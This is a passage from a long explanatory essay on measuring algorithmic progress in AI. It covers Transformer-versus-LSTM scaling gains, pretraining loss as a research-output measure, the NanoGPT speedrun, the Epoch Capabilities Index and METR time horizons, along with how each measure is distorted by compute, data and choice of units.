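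### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing factor by training each design at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for Transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. The retro and modern Transformers improved with compute at almost the same rate. The LSTM improved more slowly, with its reducible loss falling as compute to the power −0.067, compared with −0.093 for the modern Transformer.

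A small difference in exponents has a large effect. Increasing compute tenfold divides the Transformer's reducible loss by 10^0.093, or 1.24. For the same improvement, the LSTM's compute must increase by a factor of 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24. So each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute more than doubles its advantage over the LSTM. In the experiments, the advantage grew from 7.9× at a reducible loss of 3.4 to 29× at 2.5. Extrapolating the curves gives 77× at the scale of training runs in 2017.

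The other large gain that grows with scale came from a change in how developers divide compute between parameters and training text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended spending most additional compute on bigger models. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper showed that model size and training text should grow at about the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the compute this change saves, which gives about 1.2× for a run of 10^20 floating-point operations (FLOP), 3.7× for 1.3 × 10^22, and 18× for 10^24. The formula applies only if developers had been following the older advice, and for many models nobody outside the lab knows whether they were.

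At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the level the team uses for 2023, the gains are:

| Change | Compute multiplier | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan's division of compute | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's division to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything that does not depend on scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 | 100% |

This is about 2.1× a year. The total gain falls short of the 22,000× by a factor of 6.5. Better data, tokenisation, a long tail of untested methods or an error in the exponents might explain the gap.

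The extrapolation is the weakest part of the argument. Epoch AI calls it heroic, because the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP and the conclusion is about runs roughly five orders of magnitude larger. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the estimated total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. They also found little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs, and better settings might make the LSTM's curve steeper. In all these variations, the two changes that depend on scale still account for most of the progress, so the evidence for where the gains came from is much better than the evidence for their total size.

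Total progress might be much smaller at small scale, at only 20× for a run of 10^16 FLOP. That is less than the 32× that Moore's law, the historical doubling of chip density every two years, would give over a decade.

### The choice of reference model

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which old model the analyst uses for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a lab that trains a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers using the same method throughout, while increasing compute at the historical rate of about 4.1× a year.

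The compute multiplier grows by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind at each larger scale. It stays at 2× when the baseline is an ordinary Transformer. Both calculations are correct, and the first shows how much compute an LSTM would need to keep up. But the 63% growth should not be counted as new research output, because the lab in this example discovers nothing.

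Forecasts that extend the historical trend have the same problem. A lab that already uses Transformers can gain more from that discovery only by training at larger scales, and measuring those gains against an LSTM does not show how much the lab's current methods are improving. A compute multiplier should therefore be reported with its reference model and the amount of compute.

### What happens when training compute stops growing

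The usual definition of effective compute treats efficiency and physical compute as interchangeable. In its simplest form, with T for training compute and C for capability:

C = A · T

Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme case in which algorithms help only when there is enough compute to use them:

C = min(A, T) · T

The term min(A, T) is whichever of A and T is smaller. Suppose both start at 100 and double each year, but compute stops growing after year 2. (The units are arbitrary.)

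| Year | A | T | C = A · T | C = min(A, T) · T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| 2 | 400 | 400 | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| 3 | 800 | 400 | 320,000 | 160,000 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 400 | 640,000 | 160,000 |

The two formulas agree as long as compute keeps pace with algorithms, so the record up to year 2 gives no reason to prefer either. Once compute stops growing, capability keeps doubling under the first formula but stays at T², or 160,000, under the second. Even if automated researchers raised A to a million in year 5, the second formula would still give 160,000 until the lab had more compute.

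Under the second formula, an analyst could also mistake growth in compute for research progress. Suppose A had always been 1,600. With T at 100, 200 and 400, capability would again be 10,000, 40,000 and 160,000. An analyst who assumed the first formula and calculated A as C/T would get 100, 200 and 400, and would conclude that efficiency had doubled every year, when the lab had only bought enough compute to use ideas it already had.

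The experiments don't support anything as extreme as the second formula. The Transformer saves compute at every scale tested, and the savings from some smaller improvements don't depend on scale. A lab with fixed compute could still progress by finding more of both kinds of improvement. But the experiments suggest that such discoveries have been rare, and that much of the measured growth since 2017 came from using the Transformer at larger scales.

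In reply to the pessimistic reading, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected to have more compute every year. They had little reason to look for methods that work best at small scale. If compute stopped growing, or if an AI system had to improve itself on a fixed amount of it, researchers might try to get more out of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. Economists use the term directed technical change for this tendency of researchers to choose what to work on according to which resource is scarce.

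Nobody has tested this directly. In the reply's favour, slow progress at small scale is hard to interpret when the best-funded labs were aiming at something else. The compute needed to match GPT-2 has also fallen 700-fold since 2019, which suggests that efficiency at a modest level of performance can improve quickly, although better data may explain part of the fall. Against the reply, Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method whose advantage grows with scale may look unimpressive in a small test. A lab that can't afford large runs might overlook a method as important as the Transformer, even if one of its own researchers invented it.

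According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas help in small training runs but fail in large ones. A lab could ignore these failures if it only wanted methods to use at small scale, but a lab that wants to advance the frontier needs compute for large experiments as well as for the final training run.

### Better data, measured as better algorithms

Methods that need larger training runs can't explain all of the gains in efficiency. Epoch AI notes in a February 2026 post that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more naturally than methods that need larger runs. The post also compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. If efficiency improved 10× a year, the two should differ by a factor of about a million, yet their designs are not very different.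 Both are Transformers, though DeepSeek-V3 handles attention and word order differently and adds mixture-of-experts layers.

Training data has changed much more. Early developers collected text from the web and did relatively little to clean it. Developers now filter it, choose the mixture of sources carefully, and add synthetic text that other models generate for particular tasks. Beren Millidge argues, in Epoch AI's summary, that most "algorithmic" progress is really progress in data. Spending on data is consistent with this, since Surge AI, which supplies training data to AI labs, had revenue of over $1 billion as of August 2025.

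The standard method can't separate improvements in the training text from improvements in the algorithm. In the formula by Ho and colleagues, D is the number of words, regardless of their quality, so measured efficiency rises when a model learns more from each word, whether the words or the algorithm improved. Their fits attribute more of the efficiency gain to text than to model size, but small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed this result, and Epoch AI calls the result weak evidence.

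The effect of data is also hard to measure by experiment, because loss depends on the test text and researchers can't simply compare the losses of models trained and tested on different collections. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on datasets and left data out of their 3,360× total. They cite a large comparison of datasets in which the developers claimed a tenfold efficiency gain for their own dataset, while most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. A tenfold gain could account for the remaining gap of 6.5×, but it is far too small to explain a factor of a million.

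Better data is an output of research, though it is often labeled as something else. If A includes gains from data, research effort should include the people and compute that produced the data. Headcounts at AI labs leave out the contractors who write examples and grade answers, and the compute that one model uses to generate text for another may not appear in the second model's training budget. An analyst who omits these inputs would attribute the whole gain to the lab's own researchers and experiments.

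The source of the data also affects how long the gains can last. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering web text is probably a one-time improvement, since a lab can remove the duplicates and junk only once. They expect the supply of post-training data to respond more readily to spending, and AI systems could help produce that data, for example by designing practice tasks for training other models. If they are right, two labs with the same measured growth in A could have very different prospects, depending on whether the growth came from cleaning old text or from a process that can keep producing new data.

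## What does falling loss say about research output?

Several of the multipliers in the previous section came from converting a change in loss into a change in compute. An analyst could instead treat the fall in loss itself as research output, but would need to know how much compute each model used and how quickly loss falls as compute grows. This approach became more attractive in November 2026, when OpenAI published loss figures for models it had trained since 2022.

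### Loss, perplexity and the floor

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how loss is calculated. Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". If this is 25%, the loss on that token is −ln 0.25, or 1.39. If it is 50%, the loss is 0.69. The model's loss on a test text is the average loss over all its tokens.

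Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 1.39 is a perplexity of 4, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. OpenAI reports "log-perplexity", which is the same as the loss.

No model can reduce the loss to zero, because several words could reasonably follow "I really like". The irreducible loss is the loss that would remain for a predictor that knew the true probability of every continuation. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made an early attempt to measure it for English in 1951. *Know Your Limits* (2025) recounts that he had a person guess the letters of an unfamiliar passage one after another. Analysts now usually estimate the irreducible loss by fitting a scaling law, and Ho and colleagues treat it as a constant specific to the dataset.

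### From a drop in loss to a compute multiplier

The scaling law of the previous section has separate terms for model size and training text. If developers always balance the two well, it reduces to a simpler form:

L = L₀ + k (A·T)^(−s)

L₀ is the floor, and k and s are constants. Loss depends only on effective compute, the product of algorithmic efficiency A and training compute T. (This assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which is doubtful for some of the most important methods.)

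Take again an old recipe and a new one that reach losses of 3.0 and 2.9 with equal compute. To find the compute multiplier, we ask how much more compute the old recipe would need to reach 2.9:

m = ((3.0 − L₀) / (2.9 − L₀))^(1/s)

With a floor of 1.5 and an exponent of 0.1, the compute multiplier is (1.5/1.4)^10, or 1.99. On a graph of loss against compute, the drop of 0.1 is the vertical distance between the two recipes' curves, and the multiplier of 2 is the horizontal distance. Loss at fixed compute and compute at fixed loss therefore measure the same improvement, and the scaling law converts one into the other.

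The result depends on constants that the analyst has to assume. The table shows the multiplier for the same drop from 3.0 to 2.9 (all the values are illustrative):

| Assumed floor L₀ | s = 0.05 | s = 0.10 | s = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.97 | 1.40 | 1.25 |
| 1.0 | 2.79 | 1.67 | 1.41 |
| 1.5 | 3.97 | 1.99 | 1.58 |
| 2.0 | 8.23 | 2.87 | 2.02 |

The multipliers in the table range from 1.25 to more than 8, but a lab with good data faces less uncertainty than that range suggests. It can train the old recipe at several sizes and measure how much the loss falls when compute doubles. If the loss falls by about 0.1 near a loss of 3.0, only three combinations in the table fit: a floor of 0 with an exponent of 0.05, a floor of 1.5 with 0.10, or a floor of 2.0 with 0.15. All three give a multiplier of about 2, because for a small drop the lab needs only the local slope of the curve, not the floor.

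The floor matters a great deal when the drop is large. If the loss falls from 3.0 to 2.2, the same three combinations give about 500×, 2,000× and 46,000×. Nobody could tell which combination is right from training runs with losses close to 3.0.

### What OpenAI published

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He describes modern AI as mostly harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a very good text predictor, and argues that progress on such predictors is the key to understanding AI progress. He wrote the post to propose loss as a shared safety metric. Developers would agree on limits and not train past them until they could understand and monitor their models better.

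The figures are for base models, which have been pre-trained but have not gone through any later stage. OpenAI tested them all on the same set of code, which came from its own codebase and had been held out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A recent model that started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics had a loss of about 0.76. These losses are well below 3.0 because code is more predictable than ordinary prose. They correspond to typical (geometric mean) probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

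Most of the fall in loss is recent. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. It then dropped sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

Converting this into a growth rate for effective compute requires knowing the loss floor. With an exponent of 0.1, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 represents a 6× increase in effective compute if the floor is zero and a 95× increase if it is 0.5. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki acknowledges the floor is unknown. The local slope of loss against compute would help, but OpenAI's chart plots loss against date. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis.

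### Seven times faster

Within two days, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, analysed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It fitted two connected straight lines to the 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, leaving out a newer internal model. Loss falls by 0.022 a year along the first line and by 0.156 a year along the second, which begins in February 2026 and is 7.1 times as steep. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from about four to ten, as the Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

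If the scaling law holds, effective compute accelerated by even more than this. When effective compute grows by the same factor every year, the loss above the floor shrinks by the same percentage every year. Each year's fall is then smaller than the last, so steady growth in effective compute would look like a slowdown on OpenAI's chart. The formula gives the growth rate of effective compute as the yearly fall in loss divided by s(L − L₀), and the exponent s cancels when we compare two periods. If we take the loss to be 0.91 in the first period and 0.80 in the second, the growth rate rose by a factor of 8 with a floor of zero and by nearly 10 with a floor of 0.5.

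Effective compute includes physical compute, and OpenAI hasn't said how much of that it used. Suppose effective compute grew tenfold in a year. If the lab trained with the same amount of physical compute as before, its methods became ten times as efficient. If it used five times as much, they became only twice as efficient. The loss is the same in both cases. A series of best losses therefore reflects both research output and the amount of physical compute used, and the analyst can't separate the two without a figure for physical compute.

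Because loss depends on both compute and methods, it can hide research output as well as exaggerate it. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, has about the same loss as the later GPT-5.5. If OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 with much less compute, its methods had improved considerably between the two models, but their losses would show no progress.

### A backlog of old discoveries

The date of a fall in loss can also be misleading. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user called gw argues that widely known facts explain most of the jump. OpenAI had tried and failed to scale up pre-training for two years. A model codenamed Spud followed in about March 2026, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its problems with large runs, applied two years of ordinary human research in one go,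 and then trained even larger models with the computing capacity it had built up in the meantime. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 leave enough time for this. gw calls this explanation "the null hypothesis to beat", without claiming that it is certainly true, and thinks METR should have included it.

If gw is right, an analyst who fitted a research production function to these losses would get the parameters badly wrong. Imagine a lab whose research doubles efficiency every year, but which can't get a large training run to work for two years. Its best loss stays flat for that time, then drops all at once, reflecting a fourfold efficiency gain. The analyst would attribute nothing to the first two years of effort and an extraordinary return to the last few months. This matters especially now, because an observer who sees research suddenly become more productive in 2026 will naturally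 credit the AI systems that started doing some of it.

Figures from Anthropic give gw's account some support. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published its loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. One reason may be that Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was relatively flat, which makes the ratio of OpenAI's later rate to its earlier one large. If OpenAI's loss had been falling by 0.05 a year before the break instead of 0.022, the same fall of 0.156 afterwards would be a threefold acceleration. Still, one company's difficulties with large runs don't as easily explain why both companies' losses fell faster in the same year. The two labs used different test data, so the curves can't be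 compared point by point.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Outsiders can read a compute multiplier almost directly in one setting, the NanoGPT speedrun. In this public contest, which began in May 2024, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time. The starting point is a copy of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. The target is a loss of 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, and every run uses one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. Contestants can change the model's design and how it learns, but they must use the same data.

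The record fell from 45 minutes for the first entry to just under three minutes by January 2025, a factor of about 15 in eight months. Since the loss and the hardware are fixed, the ratio of the times is the multiplier, with no need to assume an exponent or a floor. No one can improve the record by buying more chips or cleaning the training text, the two things that confound the historical series.

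The rate is far higher than the 2.7× a year that Ho and colleagues estimate for the field, partly because the first entry left a lot of room for improvement. Some of the gains also came from making the chips carry out the same calculations faster, which counts as efficiency only if compute is measured as time on a given machine rather than as the number of arithmetic operations. A trick that halves the time on a model of this size may save nothing on a model thousands of times larger.

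The contest measures output much better than it measures effort. An April 2026 note, listed among METR's *Notes*, examined which contributions came from people and which from AI agents. 4o4-ai's *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT*, a summary of that work, explains that only successful ideas appear in the public record. If a contestant tried fifty changes to find one that worked, the record omits the other forty-nine, and an analyst who counts only the winning entries underestimates the effort. The agents' share is also uncertain, because the ideas they submit may already have been in their training data, in published papers or public code. That makes it hard to tell how much an agent discovered and how much it retrieved.

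Ideas also differ a lot in importance. The third record introduced Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, which METR's note describes as a breakthrough. Another deep idea, paired head attention, which changes the attention mechanism, came only with the 58th record. So contestants were still finding substantial ideas after dozens of small improvements.

Measuring spending directly avoids the problem of invisible effort. METR did this in a July 2026 study of the "expenditure horizon", which compares what people and agents achieve for a given amount of money. The study estimated that a 1% speedup costs about $2,500 when people do the work, and found that the returns to spending on agents flatten.

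The cost per 1% speedup is close to the quantity in the Jones law, which relates effort to proportional improvement. If λ is 1, the cost of each further 1% rises as A^β. With β at 0.5, for example, the 15-fold gain between the first entry and the three-minute record would multiply the cost by 3.9, so a 1% speedup that costs $2,500 at the end would have cost about $650 at the start. We could estimate β by measuring the cost at several points in the contest, but not from a single average price.

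The flattening is harder to fit into the formula. If the first thousand dollars spent on an agent buys much more progress than the tenth thousand, while people's returns fall more slowly, then a dollar of agent time does not buy a fixed amount of research effort. An analyst who added the agents' budget to the people's budget would overestimate R at high levels of spending and conclude that ideas had become harder to find.

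### How the test text and tokenizer change the number

Loss changes smoothly, which is its main advantage over a benchmark on which models go from failing every question to passing all of them. A lab can also calculate it with little compute, because the model only has to process the test text, not carry out tasks. But two losses are comparable only if they are measured on the same text, divided into tokens in the same way.

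The division into tokens matters because loss is an average per token. Suppose a file splits into 1,000 tokens and a model has a loss of 0.90 nats per token on it, for a total of 900 nats. A second tokenizer splits the same file into 900 longer tokens. A model that uses this tokenizer and predicts the file equally well also has a total of 900 nats, but its loss is 1.00 per token, so it would look much worse on a chart. The usual remedy is to divide the total by the file's length in bytes. If the file has 4,000 bytes, both models have a loss of 0.225 nats, or 0.32 bits, per byte.

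OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. If they don't, and the newer tokenizer splits code into fewer tokens, the chart understates progress in 2024 and some of the flat stretch is an artefact. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the whole curve could be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that OpenAI admits it has only a little held-out data.

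Critics also object to the choice of code as the test text. Developers now train models on more code than before, so loss on code could fall even if the models got no better at predicting anything else. Vladimir Ivanov checked this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* by calculating open-weight models' losses on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, using only text newer than the models' training data and adjusting for differences between tokenizers. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, and the choice among them made little difference to the results, which makes the objection about code less worrying. But individual datasets agreed less well, so the check doesn't rule out a problem with one small private dataset such as OpenAI's.

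A lab could also make its loss look bad, deliberately or accidentally. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that gives zero probability to every token containing the letter Z. Its loss is infinite, although it could be extremely capable. They think this case would be easy to spot, but a lab that trained its models to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in gaps, might have a loss that doesn't reflect what its models can do.

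### How well loss tracks ability

Pre-training loss excludes everything that happens after pre-training, including the reinforcement learning that developers have used since late 2024 to teach models to reason at length before they answer. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pre-training losses were roughly equal. GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capabilities and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. If loss were the output variable, the research behind o3 would count as almost no output.

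Ivanov's study of 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 gives an idea of how much progress loss leaves out. A linear formula using the base model's loss and the release date accounts for 90% of the variation in the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Among models with equal loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress would have happened at constant loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the same holds for closed models.

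The other half of the progress is a good reason to keep loss as one measure of output. According to Kaplan, loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, and Raschka finds it fascinating how well loss still correlates with performance in practice. But it can't be used to predict which abilities will appear. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted where on OpenAI's scale each capability would fall.

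The two kinds of measure also show progress accelerating at different times. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three of its four capability measures around when reasoning models arrived. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat at that time. The loss started to fall quickly in early 2026, but neither the ECI nor METR's index of capabilities showed a corresponding break.

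Techkoll describes an explanation that three METR researchers have proposed as a possibility. Models differ in how well their base model predicts text and in how effectively they use additional output, such as long chains of reasoning. The tests behind capability indices let models write as much as they need, so models that use output better can score higher even while loss barely changes. The balance between these two abilities has shifted over time in OpenAI's models. If the explanation is correct, there were at least two kinds of research output in these years, and loss measured one of them.

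## Can benchmark gains serve as the output?

Benchmarks capture much of the progress that pre-training loss misses, because later training can raise a model's test scores without changing its base model's loss. But a raw benchmark score is a poor output variable. It can't exceed 100%, and errors in the answer key often lower the real ceiling. It may also have a floor above zero, such as the 25% a model would get by guessing on four-option questions.

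Suppose models' ability rises by the same amount every year, research effort doubles every year, and the score follows an S-shaped curve (all the values are illustrative):

| Year | Score | Growth factor over the year | r from dividing growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | | |
| 2 | 11.9% | 2.51 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 26.9% | 2.26 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 50.0% | 1.86 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 73.1% | 1.46 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 88.1% | 1.20 | 0.27 |
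| 7 | 95.3% | 1.08 | 0.11 |

Ability improves steadily, but r falls from 1.33 to 0.11 because the models have fewer and fewer questions left to get right. Equal score gains also don't represent equal gains in ability, since the same improvement in ability adds 23 points in the middle of the range and 7 near either end.

A benchmark can't measure differences between models that are far too weak or too strong for it. OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. Most benchmarks saturate within a few years, and some within months, so a single benchmark can't provide a long time series.

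### One scale for many benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which joins many short series into a long one. Their formula for the score of a model on a benchmark is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. When they are equal, the model scores 50%. The slope a determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. It is steeper when the benchmark's questions are all about equally hard than when they range from easy to hard.

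The common scale comes from models that were tested on more than one benchmark. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and model A scores 88% on the first and 27% on the second. By the formula, model A is 2 units above the first benchmark's difficulty and 1 unit below the second's, so the second benchmark is 3 units harder. If model B was tested only on the first and scored 50%, and model C was tested only on the second and scored 73%, then model C is 4 units more capable than model B, even though they were never tested on the same benchmark.

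Ho and colleagues fitted capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because they do little to connect the benchmarks.

The formula doesn't use dates or compute, so it doesn't assume any trend over time. The capability of the best models rose roughly linearly, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

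A single number can't capture all the differences in how models perform across tasks. Anthropic's Claude models do better than the formula predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while some of Google's models do the reverse. The fit also depends on which benchmarks are included. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count twice, even though no model's answers had changed. Ho and colleagues think the fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models have done well on them yet.

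### Why the zero and the unit are conventions

The scores fix only the relative positions of models and benchmarks. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves C − D unchanged, so the formula predicts the same scores. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties and halving all the slopes also leaves the predicted scores unchanged.

Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 then has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The percentage increase between them depends on where the zero is placed, so it doesn't measure how much more capable GPT-5 is. On this scale the increase is 66%, but if the zero were one unit higher, the scores would be 0.60 and 1.65, and the increase would be 175%. The published ECI uses a different scale, which Epoch AI chose to make the numbers easier to read.

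Growth rates and elasticities are therefore meaningless for the index itself, so Cunningham and colleagues use exp(ECI), for which the choice of zero doesn't affect r. The exponential also suits the data because the index rises linearly while compute and research effort grow exponentially.

But r still depends on the unit. If the index were rescaled to have ten points for every original point, r would be ten times as large. An analyst who uses exp(ECI) needs a reason from outside the index to prefer one unit over another.

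### Dividing the gain between software and compute

Training compute supplies such a reason. Ho and colleagues relate a model's capability to its training compute T by a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

C = k ln T + b

The constant k determines how much capability comes from more compute, and b rises as algorithms and data improve. To separate the two effects, Ho and colleagues estimated k within three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in a family share a training recipe but differ in size, so differences in capability should come from compute alone.

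The average k was 0.168, which means that ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. With k fixed, b can be calculated for each model, and at the frontier it rose by 0.297 units a year. Better software would therefore raise capability by about 0.30 units a year even if training compute stayed the same. To get the same gain from compute alone, a lab would need e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute, and this factor is the yearly compute multiplier.

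Subtracting the software estimate of 0.30 from the overall trend of 0.55 leaves about 0.25 units a year for growth in compute. This is approximate because the software estimate excludes distilled models (ones that learned from another model's outputs), while the overall trend includes them.

The software estimate depends heavily on k. The first two Llama families give 0.18 and 0.20, which imply multipliers of 5× and 4× a year. Llama 3.1 gives 0.12, which implies 20×. With a lower k, compute explains less of the improvement, so more of it is credited to software, and matching a given software gain takes more compute. Ho and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 differs and are suspicious of it, but they had no strong reason to leave it out. Across all three families, the confidence intervals run from 1× to 50× a year. In capability units, software contributes between about 0.1 and 0.5 a year.

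They also assume that new algorithms leave k unchanged, although a switch like the one from LSTMs to Transformers would raise it.

If the capability index, C, is linear in the log of effective compute with slope k, then exp(C/k) is proportional to effective compute. The software part of effective compute is algorithmic efficiency, A, so we can use the index to estimate A from benchmark scores. The unit is no longer arbitrary, but all of the uncertainty in k carries over to the estimate.

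### Time horizon

A model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes with 50% probability, has easily understood units. To measure it, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs AI models on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating each model's success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, the tasks come from RE-Bench (machine-learning research engineering), HCAST (a broader set of software tasks) and SWAA (short tasks).

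Unlike the ECI, a horizon has a true zero, so ratios make sense. It also has no ceiling as long as someone can supply longer tasks. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, or 3.3× a year. A LessWrong post also called *METR Time Horizons* reports a doubling time of about three and a half months for recent models, which is more than 10× a year. Halving the doubling time doubles the growth rate, which doubles r unless research effort also began growing faster.

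Doubling the horizon may still not be an equal achievement at every length. Suppose a model makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate per hour of human work. Halving that rate doubles the horizon, whether from one minute to two or from one week to two. But a model that learned to notice and repair its mistakes could complete tasks of almost any length, so a modest change in ability would raise its horizon sharply. An analyst who counts doublings as output would record a huge research output for the year of that change.

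The horizon and the capability index track each other closely. Ho and colleagues found that capability explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, with

horizon = exp(3.69 C − 4.58)

So the horizon is roughly a power of exp(C), just as algorithmic efficiency is. This makes it possible to express one year of software progress, 0.297 units at fixed compute, in all three measures. If research effort doubles each year, they give very different values of r (my assumption about effort is only for illustration):

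| Output | Growth factor per year from software | r |
|---|---|---|
| exp(C), on the WinoGrande scale | 1.35 | 0.43 |
| Time horizon | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Algorithmic efficiency, from exp(C/k) | 5.9 | 2.6 |

None of the three values is more correct than the others, and the threshold for self-sustaining progress would differ in the same proportions.

The task suite limits how long a time horizon can be measured, because models now complete many of the longest tasks and there is little data to fit the curve beyond them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that measurement has become more difficult. They add much longer tasks, but the lengths of these tasks are estimates of how long people would take, as Newsroom America explains in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable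 Tasks* (2026). An error in those estimates would carry over directly into the horizon.

The suite also consists mostly of software tasks with a clear test of success. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks because a program can check the answers and reward the model. A fast-growing horizon may therefore partly reflect where developers have concentrated their training.

### When compute drives the algorithms

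Horizon growth combines better software with more compute, so it can't serve as research output until someone separates the two. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that the horizon H depends only on effective compute, A·T. If H is a power of effective compute with exponent γ, then:

growth of H = γ × (growth of A + growth of T)

They then assume that A follows the Jones law, with experimental compute as the only input to research. In steady growth, A grows r times as fast as experimental compute. If experimental and training compute grow at the same rate, the two equations combine into:

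growth of H = γ (1 + r) × growth of compute

Whitfill and colleagues derived the power law from the observation that the horizon and OpenAI's research compute both grew at constant rates. They checked it on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where compute varies but the algorithms are nearly the same. For most of these models, they inferred the horizon from other benchmarks. A single slope fitted the data well over about four orders of magnitude. After each combination of family and benchmark was given its own starting level, the slope explained 91% of the remaining variation. Adjusting for how well each model balanced size and training text raised this to 95%. The curve levelled off a little at the top, and the team doesn't consider two families decisive evidence.

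Their estimate of software progress is about 3.5× a year. Such estimates are very uncertain because they depend heavily on γ. In round numbers, a horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3× a year. If γ is 0.45, effective compute must have grown about 14×, and if training compute grew 4×, software accounts for the remaining 3.5×. Software's share would be more than 7× if γ were 0.35, and only 1.8× if γ were 0.6.

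The model also implies that the split between software and compute measures how much capability came through each channel, but not what caused the progress in algorithms. Labs discover better algorithms by running experiments, and they had far more compute for experiments every year. The 0.30 units a year that Ho and colleagues attribute to software is therefore not an estimate of what labs would achieve if they stopped buying chips. If experimental compute is the only input, halving the growth of compute eventually halves the growth of A as well, and the horizon grows half as fast.

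This makes a large difference to forecasts. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, models would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend implies.

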